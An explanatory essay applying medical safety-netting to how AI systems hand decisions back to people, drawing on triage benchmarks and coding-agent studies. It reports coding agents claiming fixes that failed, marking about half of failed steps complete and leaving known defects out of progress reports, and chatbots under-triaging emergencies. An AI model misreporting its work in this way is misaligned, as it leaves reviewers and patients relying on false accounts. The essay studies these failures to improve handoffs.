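# How AI systems should convey uncertainty and escalation conditions when they hand a decision back to people

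## What medical safety-netting is and why it bears on AI handoffs

Safety-netting is the medical practice of telling a patient what is uncertain, what to watch for, and when and where to seek further help. General practitioners (GPs) developed it because they often have to send people home without a firm diagnosis. AI systems now leave people in a similar position. A chatbot answers a question about a symptom, and the person decides whether to see a doctor. A coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, reports what it did at the end of its turn. Somebody else then has to act, usually with less information than the system had about what it checked and skipped.

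When tests show nothing alarming, emergency doctors often send patients with abdominal pain home without finding the cause. Over a quarter of emergency patients with abdominal pain leave with a diagnosis of "nonspecific abdominal pain", according to *Risk Factors for Early Return Visits to the Emergency Department*. Very occasionally, the cause is serious. *Incidence, Predictors, and Outcomes of Emergency Surgery Following a Return Visit*, an analysis of 454,330 emergency visits, found that 0.05% of discharges, or about one in 2,000, ended in emergency surgery on a return visit. Patients with abdominal pain were 3.62 times as likely to need it. Those who had surgery on their return did no worse than those who had it on their first visit. This suggests that a missed diagnosis is often recoverable if the patient comes back, though the comparison leaves out patients who never did.

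*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the second case. A user asked a coding agent to repair a server that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and told the user that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, but only the user's own check revealed that the edit did not solve the problem.

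The agent's report was a handoff, the point at which an AI system passes a decision or task, and responsibility for what happens next, to a person (the recipient). The reverse is *delegation*, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as the transfer of authority to carry out a task from a person to a system. Residual risk is the chance, remaining after a handoff, that something serious is wrong or will go wrong, such as an inflamed appendix that does not yet show or a table that does not exist. An escalation condition is an instruction to the recipient for dealing with that risk, in the form "if X happens, do Y by time Z". A clinician might tell the patient, "If the pain is worse by this evening, come back here tonight." The agent could have written, "If you still see missing-table errors when you restart, send me the startup log before you change anything else."

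### Neighbour's three questions

Roger Neighbour, a British GP, introduced the idea of safety-netting in his 1987 book *The Inner Consultation*. He proposed that doctors ask themselves three questions before a consultation ends: What do I expect to happen if I am right? How will I know if I am wrong? What would I do then?

The questions suit general practice, where most consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. As *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* points out, some diseases present atypically or cannot be detected early, so some diagnostic error is inevitable however careful the doctor is. GPs often wait to see how an illness develops, since it tends either to resolve or to become easier to identify. Waiting is reasonable only if the patient can tell which of the two is happening and knows what to do about it.

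Neighbour's questions are addressed to the doctor, and the patient hears only what the doctor makes of the answers. Writers have since broadened the term to cover other work, including staff training, liaison between clinicians and chasing test results. Cancer Research UK's guidance, last reviewed in July 2025, treats safety-netting as monitoring patients until their symptoms are explained or resolved and someone has acted on every result. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, intended to let two people watching the same recorded consultation agree on whether safety-netting occurred. It defines safety-netting *advice* as information that helps a patient or carer recognise the need for more medical help if the condition fails to improve, changes or causes concern. A more recent review protocol,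 *Health care professionals' communication of safety-netting advice to patients with musculoskeletal conditions*, adopts the same definition.

Edwards and colleagues counted a statement as safety-netting advice only if it was contingent, mostly in the form "if x happens then do y". They coded planned follow-up separately. In their example of planned follow-up, a GP tells a patient with back pain to make "an appointment with me in a couple of weeks' time". Their contingent example is "If it's not better in 2 weeks then come back". The interval is the same, but the first patient returns whatever happens, while the second has to judge whether they are better. Contingent advice fails when the recipient does not recognise the sign or hesitates to act on it. Planned follow-up fails when nobody keeps the appointment or when the illness worsens before it. An AI system that offers only one of them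 can miss problems the other would catch.

### The realist review

*Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to describe what good safety-netting consists of. It draws on 95 documents from ten countries, 58 of them from the UK, and on work with a panel of six primary care professionals and five patients.

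Their method, the realist review, asks how an intervention works, for whom and under what circumstances, whereas the more familiar kind of review pools trial results to estimate how large an effect is. The reviewers look for causal explanations in interviews, surveys, guidelines and opinion pieces, and write each one as a configuration of context, mechanism and outcome. One explanation is roughly that patients fear doctors will label them time-wasters if they return with the same complaint. When the clinician explicitly invites them back, even for the same symptoms (context), returning feels legitimate (mechanism), and they seek help when they need it (outcome). The reviewers rate how credible each explanation is and combine them into a "programme theory", an account of how the intervention produces its results.

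The findings fall into four domains:

- *The content of the advice.* It should fit the patient, explain the uncertainty and the reasons for the plan, describe the expected course of the illness, and name the specific situations that should cause concern. Patients wanted plain language, but they did not want clinicians to leave out technical information that would help them understand. They also needed something to take away and consult later.
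- *Additional considerations.* Previous missed diagnoses, bad experiences of health care, first-time parenthood or a pandemic can all make a patient less receptive, and the clinician should address them. Remote consultations need more careful listening and questioning because there are fewer non-verbal cues.
- *Agreeing the plan.* Clinician and patient should settle it together, including who is responsible for follow-up, and the clinician should invite the patient to return.
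- *Documentation.* The record should hold enough detail for the next clinician to understand what care the patient received and continue it.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues derive 15 recommendations from these and use the wording to show how credible each one is. Ten begin with "offer", which signals high credibility, and five with "consider", which signals moderate credibility. The "consider" group includes checking that the patient has understood, and giving safety-netting advice to every patient with an uncertain diagnosis. They also argue that safety-netting should develop throughout the consultation rather than be left to the last 30 seconds. Applied to AI systems, that advice counts against simply adding a standard warning to the end of an answer.

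Few of the studies behind these recommendations are randomised trials. Of the 95 documents, 64 were research articles, including 36 qualitative studies and only 2 randomised trials. Even those two trials seem peripheral to the subject. Of the randomised trials in the reference list, one compared generic with tailored feedback about health risks, and the other trained GPs in shared decision-making and risk communication with patients whose conditions were already known. Neither directly addresses what to tell someone whose diagnosis is still open.

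The shortage of research is partly excusable. Edwards and colleagues note that an ethics committee might object to a trial in which some patients went without safety-netting, because the practice is so ingrained. In *Safety netting*, Neighbour (2018) doubted that more research was needed, since he saw the practice as more a habit of mind than a technique. His view is a fair defence of asking "what if?", but it does little to justify any particular wording. A trial could compare two wordings without depriving any patient of advice.

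One substantial trial, *CASNET2*, has reported since the review. It tested an electronic tool that lets GP practices record the safety-netting advice they give to patients with possible cancer and reminds staff to follow up. ISRCTN's *Testing an electronic safety netting system to help GPs follow up patients* (2019), the trial's registry entry, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. Across 52 practices and 9,803 patients with cancer, the average time from first recorded symptom to referral was 42 days shorter after the tool went live, and the time to diagnosis was 25 days shorter. The plain-language results give no margins of error, but they are still the best sign that safety-netting can change what happens to patients. The trial tested record-keeping and reminders, so it does not show which words make a patient come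 back.

Designers of AI handoffs can take from medicine a well-argued list of what to include and why each item should help, but not an estimate of how much the items help.

### Three kinds of AI handoff

Of all AI handoffs, advice to a member of the public most closely resembles a GP consultation. Someone asks an AI system about a pain, a contract or a strange noise from the boiler, gets an answer, and has to decide alone what to do. They usually have no training in the subject and may be frightened.

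In a transfer of control, the AI system stops and a professional or operator takes over. The recipient may be an overseer, who supervises the system and steps in when needed. In customer service, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history to a human representative, and how Intercom's Fin can add a summary of what it attempted. Neither tests whether the person receiving the case has understood it. In medicine, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that talks to patients but must leave individual medical advice to a physician. A second agent screens each message before it is sent and rewrites any that contain such advice.

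A work report goes to someone who reviews what an agent has done, such as the developer with the missing tables. Reviewers often have the skill to find the fault and full access to the work, but they did not watch the agent do it, so where they look depends largely on the report.

The same model can produce any of these handoffs, and in that sense the kind a recipient gets is a design decision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, concludes that what people could know, see, stop or undo when an agent failed depended on how someone had deployed it, not on which model it ran.

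### Where the analogy holds and where it may fail

An AI handoff poses the same core problem as the end of a medical consultation. One party has examined the matter and is about to stop, some risk remains, and only the recipient, who will live with the result, will be there if a problem appears. Neighbour's questions apply unchanged. For the database repair, the agent would have answered that the server should start without errors, that the same errors would mean the fix had failed, and that the next step would be to check whether the new routine had created any tables. Answering just the second question would have suggested a test the agent could perhaps have run itself.

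Safety-netting fits AI handoffs best when the recipient is a member of the public, because nearly all of the review concerns people without medical training. Professionals and reviewers need less help with vocabulary, and for them the most useful recommendation is the one on documentation, which Friedemann Smith and colleagues wrote with the next clinician in mind. A patient whose appendicitis is worsening will feel it, but many faults in an agent's work have no noticeable symptoms until a particular combination of events occurs, so "watch for X" may have to become "run this check".

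Availability ought to be the great advantage of an AI system. People often leave hospital without understanding their instructions, and they cannot ring the doctor at midnight to hear them again. An AI system can repeat itself as often as they like, without their worrying about wasting its time, but they have to know what to ask. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 4,799 questions about the state of the work to coding agents across 37 tasks. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. Another language model, given only the agents' reports, could answer 52.0%, though the figure for people may differ. In one case the agent had found that, under certain settings, changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error. Its progress reports left this out, so a supervisor would have had no reason to ask about it. The agents also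 answered with their full working context intact, whereas an agent that resumes work in a new session depends on whatever records exist, as Yang and colleagues observe.

A harder problem is that the system may not know what it missed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can keep building on their own code. The agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests had passed, and in many failures the session already contained evidence of the defect. If escalation conditions came only from the agent's stated doubts, these handoffs would have none. Doctors also miss things, so they warn patients with unexplained abdominal pain about appendicitis because such pain sometimes turns out to be appendicitis, even if they have no particular doubts about the patient in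 front of them. An AI handoff could likewise base its conditions on how such tasks usually fail, however confident the agent is about this one.

The AI system may also receive no information about how the case ended. A GP whose patient returns with a perforated appendix finds out that the advice was too weak. The database agent received feedback only because the user came back to the same conversation. If the user had fixed the routine by hand, the agent would have received no sign that its report was wrong. Emergency doctors also have this problem to some extent. Learning the outcome requires a deliberate follow-up process, such as the reminders in *CASNET2*.

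Friedemann Smith and colleagues also stress continuity of care, both the relationship between doctor and patient and the record that passes between clinicians. They cite research linking greater continuity to fewer emergency admissions and lower mortality, perhaps because patients who trust a doctor follow the advice. An AI system may have a long record of a person or nothing before the first message, and even a long record is not a relationship. The nearest medical equivalent is probably an out-of-hours doctor seeing a patient for the first time. Friedemann Smith and colleagues think careful safety-netting may matter even more in that setting, but only 16 of their 95 documents came from urgent, walk-in or out-of-hours care, compared with 43 from ordinary daytime general practice.

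## Making clear what the person should do now

A handoff should begin with the one thing the person should do now. Someone with a sore leg might need to answer a question, rest and keep an eye on it, book an appointment, or go to hospital. The choices outside medicine are much the same: answer a question, wait and watch, or seek ordinary or urgent help.

Advice about what to do if things change is separate from advice about what to do now, and depends on it. "Come back if the pain gets worse" makes sense only to someone who knows they should stay at home for now. When a reply suggests rest, a doctor's appointment and an ambulance in successive paragraphs, each under a different condition, the reader has to work out how urgent the problem is, which is what they came to ask. Many people use chatbots when they are deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites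 a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used one for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### CARE-Bench

CARE-Bench tests whether a model recommends the right action at each point as a patient gradually reveals more. It draws on existing medical consultations, some of them simulated, and on patient messages paired with clinicians' follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 rewrote each one as a sequence of up to three patient messages. This gave 500 cases and 1,059 points at which a model must reply knowing only what the patient has said so far. Each point has one correct action. For 59% of them, that action comes from the original clinician's recommendation or "if this, then that" rule. At most of the others, an essential fact is missing.

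The study tested 11 models on 269 disclosures held back for testing. Each model replied once to the patient's words alone and once with a short prompt added. GPT-5.5 then recorded the strongest action each reply told the patient to take now, ignoring warnings about symptoms that might appear later. The table gives the share of disclosures for which the models chose the correct action, averaged across all 11.

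| Correct action | Disclosures | Without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent professional care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care (same day or emergency) | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

These percentages are *recall*, which is how often a model chose an action when the disclosure called for it. *Precision* is how often an action was right when the model chose it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. With precision of 70% and recall of 35%, F1 is about 47%. Macro-F1, the benchmark's main score, is the average of the four actions' F1 scores, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. A model that always recommended a routine appointment would be right 35% of the time here, but its macro-F1 would be 13%.

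Macro-F1 ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 without the prompt and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it, and ten of the 11 models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 44.5 to 63.4, the highest score, while Llama 4 Scout, the best model without the prompt, fell from 50.4 to 49.6. Models with similar scores could make opposite errors. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%) but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet call for it. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those cases but failed to recommend it in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

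The models did worst when they needed to ask a question. Even with the prompt, they asked the needed clarifying question in only 33.5% of the cases that called for one, and most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The prompt told them to ask questions "only when more information is needed" to choose an action. The word "only" may have held some of them back, though they did even worse without the prompt. The prompted models were much better at using facts than at noticing that facts were missing. Once a patient had disclosed everything, they were right 73.9% of the time on the public half of the test. They got every step of a case right in just 34.9% of cases.

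CARE-Bench cannot show how often skipping a question was dangerous. Its scoring treats asking as the mildest of the four actions, so every failure to ask counts as over-triage (advising more urgent action than the case warrants), even when the reply told someone with a possibly serious illness to rest at home. A reply that recommends an appointment and also asks a question counts as recommending an appointment, although a clinician might reasonably do both. The automatic coding seems sound enough for the broad findings, because two human reviewers agreed with it on 95% and 85% of a sample of 120 replies.

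### Rewriting the dizziness reply

In the benchmark's opening example, a user wrote to ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply began by telling the user to sit or lie down, avoid driving and stairs, sip water, and eat something light. It then said to call 911 or get to emergency care if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of 12 other symptoms. Two more sentences repeated much of that list, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic, and a list of common causes followed. The questions that could have settled what to do came last, after roughly 160 words.

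Hua, Na and Ayubcha call this a problem of mixed action signals. Almost every sentence is defensible by itself, but together they tell a dizzy person to have a snack, call an ambulance and answer a questionnaire. "New/severe" makes it worse, because dizziness is new for many people who ask about it. According to the benchmark, the right present action is to answer a question, with brief safety precautions. A reply along those lines might read:

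> Sit down. Call 911 instead of replying if you have any of these right now: weakness or numbness, trouble speaking or seeing, sudden trouble walking, a sudden severe headache, chest pain, trouble breathing, or fainting. If you have none, tell me when the dizziness started and whether you have hit your head or changed any medicine.

This version is about a third of the original length. The list of symptoms now serves as both the warning and the first question, so someone having a stroke does not need to wait for a second message. This version leaves out the causes and the snack because they do not help decide how urgent the problem is. Advice about what to do if the dizziness returns can wait until the system knows enough to suggest staying at home. How many signs the list should include is a separate question, and only a test with real users could show whether they act on this version more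 reliably.

### Asking before advising

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants interview patients before advising them. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a usable description of the problem, which doctors close by taking a history. Most medical tests of AI skip history-taking because they use cases that a clinician has already written up.

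The team's physicians wrote four cases that begin with a short, misspelled message. In one, a patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. The next three messages add that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection, has stomach pain and is breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The other cases involve a 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain, a 25-year-old with chest pain, and someone with a swollen calf after a long journey.

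Three models handled each case with and without an added instruction, for 12 conversations per condition. The instruction told them to start with the few questions whose answers would most change the urgency, before giving any home-care steps or list of causes. It also told them to say plainly whether a risky plan was safe, match the recommendation to the urgency, and give anyone they sent for care a short summary to read to a clinician.

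With the instruction, the number of conversations in which the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything fell from 9 of 12 to none, and the number with a summary for a clinician rose from none to 10. The instruction asked for both changes, so this mainly shows that the models complied, but that is useful because the instruction is only a few lines long. A flat ban on early advice may also work better than the CARE-Bench prompt, which let the model judge whether it needed to ask, though this is only a guess based on four cases with one run of each.

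The instruction did less to improve the quality of the questions. In the vomiting case, one of the three instructed models asked about existing medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked about diabetes or insulin. Hua and colleagues then ran a harder version in which a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it, but the long journey came up in all six runs of the calf case. A model can ask questions first and still miss an essential one, so designers might do better to specify the essential questions for each common complaint, such as questions about diabetes and medicines for vomiting.

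Without the instruction, the models still corrected patients in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient announced an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep with possible ketoacidosis. In the ninth, a model took a misspelled plan "to drink and sleep" to mean drinking water. In the chest-pain case, all three models began with emergency signs and questions. The models had trouble mostly with complaints that sounded harmless. Most such complaints are harmless, but the study included no ordinary stomach bugs or pulled muscles, so it cannot show how much needless questioning the instruction would cause.

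### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the recommendation itself in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health is a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether someone had offered false reassurance or alarm. Three physicians set the correct answer for each vignette on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

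ChatGPT Health advised less urgent action than the case warranted in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). It advised more urgent action than warranted in 83 of 128 non-urgent responses (65%), mostly by one step, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93% correct for those that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours.

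The emergency figure comes from two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, the system identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. The errors seem to occur in emergencies that are still developing, but two conditions are too few to show how common the problem is.

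Reassurance from family or friends had a narrower effect than the abstract suggests. In borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted two neighbouring answers, adding a comment such as a friend saying it was "nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). But some of the comments were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear-cut cases the comments had no significant effect. Since someone else's opinion can change the recommendation in a borderline case, there is reason to ask about the symptoms that person dismissed.

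The researchers also examined a banner that links users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one man who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms and in none of 16 when his message also included normal test results. One of the senior authors, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement support the claim that the alerts were inconsistent better than the claim that they were inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 where there was no method, but all 23 came from a single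 scenario. Either way, users could not rely on it. The written replies to the man recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians accepted, but that recommendation doesn't give him anyone to call before the appointment.

### Criticism, OpenAI's reply and later tests

The study's prompt required a single letter from A to D, even if the system "would normally ask clarifying questions". This ruled out one of the four present actions. In the article's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee objected that real patients do not write such prompts and that the system might hedge more in free-form replies. The same referee later observed that the 960 responses were not 960 separate stress tests, since most of the variations barely changed the outcome. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that they needed a standard format to isolate the effect of each variation. They also argued that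 tidy clinical information probably made the task easier than real use.

OpenAI made an objection similar to the referee's. According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while safety work continued. Pulse Today reported that the company also said it continually updates the model. The point about conversation is fair, but follow-up questions help patients only if the assistant asks the right ones and patients read far enough to answer them. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji*, Ranji considered the study alongside an Oxford trial of people using chatbots and concluded that accuracy depends heavily on the information supplied. Patients often do not know which facts matter until someone asks.

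Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer general-purpose models on the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models under-triaged in 50% of responses when they could answer freely and 21% when they had to answer with one letter.

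The free-form answers to the ketoacidosis case without test results explain much of the gap. They typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges coded many of these answers as "within 24–48 hours", which counts as a failure on this scale. CARE-Bench would probably code the same advice as urgent care, since its urgent category includes same-day care. The clinician who audited a sample doubted that the patient in the asthma case needed to go to the emergency department. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge, each format produced a new reply, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice, not just in the scoring.

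Their results weaken the 52% figure as a measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they do not show that the free-form replies were clear. About 60% of free-form answers made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report, and only 37% asked a direct question. "Check your glucose and ketones now" is a good immediate step for someone with diabetes and a meter, provided it comes first and the rest of the reply does not distract from it. Nobody tested what patients would do after reading these answers.

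More recent models look better, though none of these re-tests used ChatGPT Health. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions differ from Ramaswamy's, so the drop from 52% does not measure progress. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians judged GPT-5.5 Instant to miss fewer warning signs and referrals than both older models and physicians writing their own answers.

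A reply that omits less can still present its items in the wrong order. Hua and colleagues reproduce a reply that GPT-5.5 Instant gave to the vomiting message in July 2026. It starts with possible causes, moves on to sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and bananas, lists seven reasons to seek urgent care, and only then asks about major medical conditions. A reviewer would find few omissions, but a patient who hasn't mentioned their diabetes might stop reading at the food advice, before reaching the reasons to seek urgent care or the question about medical conditions.

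### Which warnings must come first

Requiring an assistant to ask questions before giving advice could be dangerous. Some users will close the chat after the first message, and someone having a stroke loses time with every exchange. An assistant that asked three rounds of questions before mentioning an ambulance would be worse than one that put the warning deep in a long reply. Neither CARE-Bench nor the preformulation study followed real users, so they cannot show how many people would leave before answering.

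Both sets of researchers allow early warnings, however. The recommended response to dizziness includes brief precautions, and Hua and colleagues did not count emergency warnings as premature advice. Several of their instructed models gave such warnings alongside their first questions. The researchers' main concern is home-care advice based on an unchecked guess, such as advice that treats a possible blood clot as a pulled muscle.

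The useful distinction is between what may already be true and what may happen later. "If you have chest pain now, call 911" cannot wait for an answer. "If the pain is worse tonight, come back" can wait until the assistant has enough information to suggest staying at home. Three sorts of warning belong in the first message, before the questions or as part of them:

- *Signs of an emergency that may already be under way*, where minutes matter and the person can recognise the sign. The researchers quoted by Mount Sinai advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot.
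- *A warning against a dangerous plan*, if the person has mentioned one or the symptom makes one likely. Examples are driving while dizzy, massaging a calf that may contain a clot, or going to sleep after missing insulin and vomiting all night.
- *Where to get help now with thoughts of suicide*. The reply itself should give the crisis line and tell anyone in immediate danger to go to an emergency department, whether or not a banner appears.

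If the person has already reported an emergency sign, the assistant should tell them what to do without an "if". Someone who writes that they are dizzy and one arm has gone weak should be told "Call 911 now", and any questions can wait until help is on the way. If the assistant needs an answer first, it should say what to do if the person cannot give one. The ketoacidosis replies did this well by telling patients who had no way to check their glucose or ketones to go to the emergency department.

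## Stating what is uncertain

A useful statement of uncertainty has to make clear which kind of doubt remains. When an AI system tells a patient "I could be wrong," the reason may be that the illness is hard to identify, that the patient left something out, or that nobody ran the test that would settle it. The patient would watch for a change in the first case, answer a question in the second, and ask about the test in the third.

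### Five things a recipient may need to know

One case in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* shows how the kinds of uncertainty differ. A 40-year-old man has had abdominal pain, bloating and diarrhoea on and off for three years. He has no warning signs of cancer, and his blood and stool tests are normal. He probably has irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which no test can confirm.

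| What is uncertain | In this case | What the man can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| What the likeliest answer is | IBS | Treat the symptoms as IBS for now |
| What else it could be | Inflammatory bowel disease or, very rarely, bowel cancer | Report any blood in his stool instead of blaming IBS |
| What information is missing | Whether he has lost weight, if he has not said | Answer the question |
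| What nobody has checked | The inside of the bowel, which needs a colonoscopy (a camera examination) | Ask whether the test is worth its risks |
| How reliable the adviser is on such cases | How often "IBS" proves wrong after normal tests | Decide whether to get a second opinion |

The most likely answer determines what the person does now. The alternatives, missing facts and unchecked points can each change that action, because each comes with something specific to do. A general statement about reliability seldom helps. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that people often accept wrong answers even though the major AI platforms all warn that their systems make mistakes. The warning is the same for every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt a particular one. A measured error rate for similar cases would be more useful, but few systems can supply one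 for the question at hand.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, make a similar argument about AI agents that pass work to one another. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while weak search results call for another search. The next agent cannot tell from a single confidence score which of these to do.

An honest statement of uncertainty can be a burden if the person who hears it still can't tell when to act. In *Navigating uncertain illness trajectories for young children with serious infectious illness*, a mother recalls a doctor warning that her daughter could get worse before she got better, and telling her to watch the girl's breathing. The girl did get worse, more than once, and her mother had no idea "what's that cut-off" between an expected bad night and a dangerous one.

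### What doctors say

Doctors often don't mention uncertainty. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* (Colliers, Philips and colleagues, 2022) analysed videos of 77 consultations with 19 GPs in Antwerp. In most of them, the GP did not discuss uncertainty. The GPs gave full safety-netting advice in 10 of the 14 consultations that ended with an antibiotic prescription, but in only 16 of the 63 that ended without one. They may have been less worried about patients who did not need antibiotics, but most of those patients went home without full advice on what to do if the GP was wrong.

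In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, 36 hospital doctors read the bowel case and two others, then told an interviewer what they would say to each patient. They gave some safety-netting advice in 78 of the 108 encounters, but acknowledged that their diagnosis might be wrong in only 14: one for the bowel case, one for a severe headache with a normal scan, and 12 for unexplained chest pain.

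One doctor told the chest-pain patient that a heart problem was unlikely but that nobody could be certain, adding, "we don't want you putting symptoms down to indigestion in the future". This is unusually good advice because the doctor warned the patient about the mistake they were most likely to make. Another doctor never mentioned angina but felt that the advice to return had "kind of implied it". A patient who has just heard that every test was normal may well miss the implication.

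Many of the doctors held back because they did not want to cause worry or needless return visits, but they were partly guessing about these effects. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, the larger study these cases come from, some doctors thought that admitting uncertainty would increase worry and damage trust, while others expected the opposite.

Saying nothing about uncertainty can also falsely reassure patients, who then take a provisional diagnosis as final and explain away new symptoms. The review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes patients with late cancer diagnoses whose GPs had often attributed their symptoms to something harmless without discussing the alternatives. Other research cited in the vignette study found that patients like these often did not reconsider worsening symptoms because they trusted the original explanation. These accounts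 come only from people who turned out to have cancer, and they cannot show how many would have returned sooner after a fuller explanation or how many healthy people it would have frightened.

### How patients react

The wording of uncertainty seems to affect how people respond to advice. In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018), 71 parents each read one of three versions of a consultation about a child's abdominal pain. The doctor was "not sure" of the diagnosis, listed several possibilities, or said what was most likely. Parents who read the "not sure" version thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the advice. Parents responded about equally well to the other two versions. This favours "most likely X, possibly Y" over a bare "I don't know", although 71 people reading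 about an imaginary visit is weak evidence.

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 studies and reports mixed reactions to doctors expressing uncertainty. In one study, patients were more satisfied with doctors who openly admitted uncertainty, but only when the doctors also gave information, spoke positively and treated the patient as a partner. Patients may react badly to "I don't know" because many doctors say nothing more.

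A later randomised study gives more support for openness about uncertainty. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the public two videos of the same consultation, one with several statements of uncertainty and one with none. About 64% preferred the more uncertain doctor. The uncertain version raised worry by 1.14 points on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.67) but did not significantly change trust in the doctor or the doctor's perceived competence. The participants were mostly over 50 and well educated, and because the uncertain version mixed several kinds of wording, the study cannot show which phrases worked.

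In the same study, when people heard about the uncertainty, their stated likelihood of seeking help for worsening or persistent symptoms rose by 0.31 points (99% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.84), which is compatible with a small benefit or none. The most important question is whether they are more likely to come back when they should, and no study has yet followed real patients to find out.

### Words, numbers and frequencies

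Words such as "likely" are quick to read but vague. Readers still rank them in the right order. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people had the least confidence in AI answers that began "I am not sure", more in those beginning "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those beginning "I am sure". But readers cannot tell from these phrases how often each kind of answer is right, and that can differ between systems.

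For example, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often one question-answering method gave correct answers, grouped by the words the model used. The researchers ran the method with two language models, Qwen and Llama.

| Wording of the answer | Correct with Qwen | Correct with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
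| None of these | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Most of the answers that Qwen called "likely" were wrong. Answers without any such wording, which made up 67% of the total, were right more often. Someone who took "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would have relied on answers that were mostly wrong.

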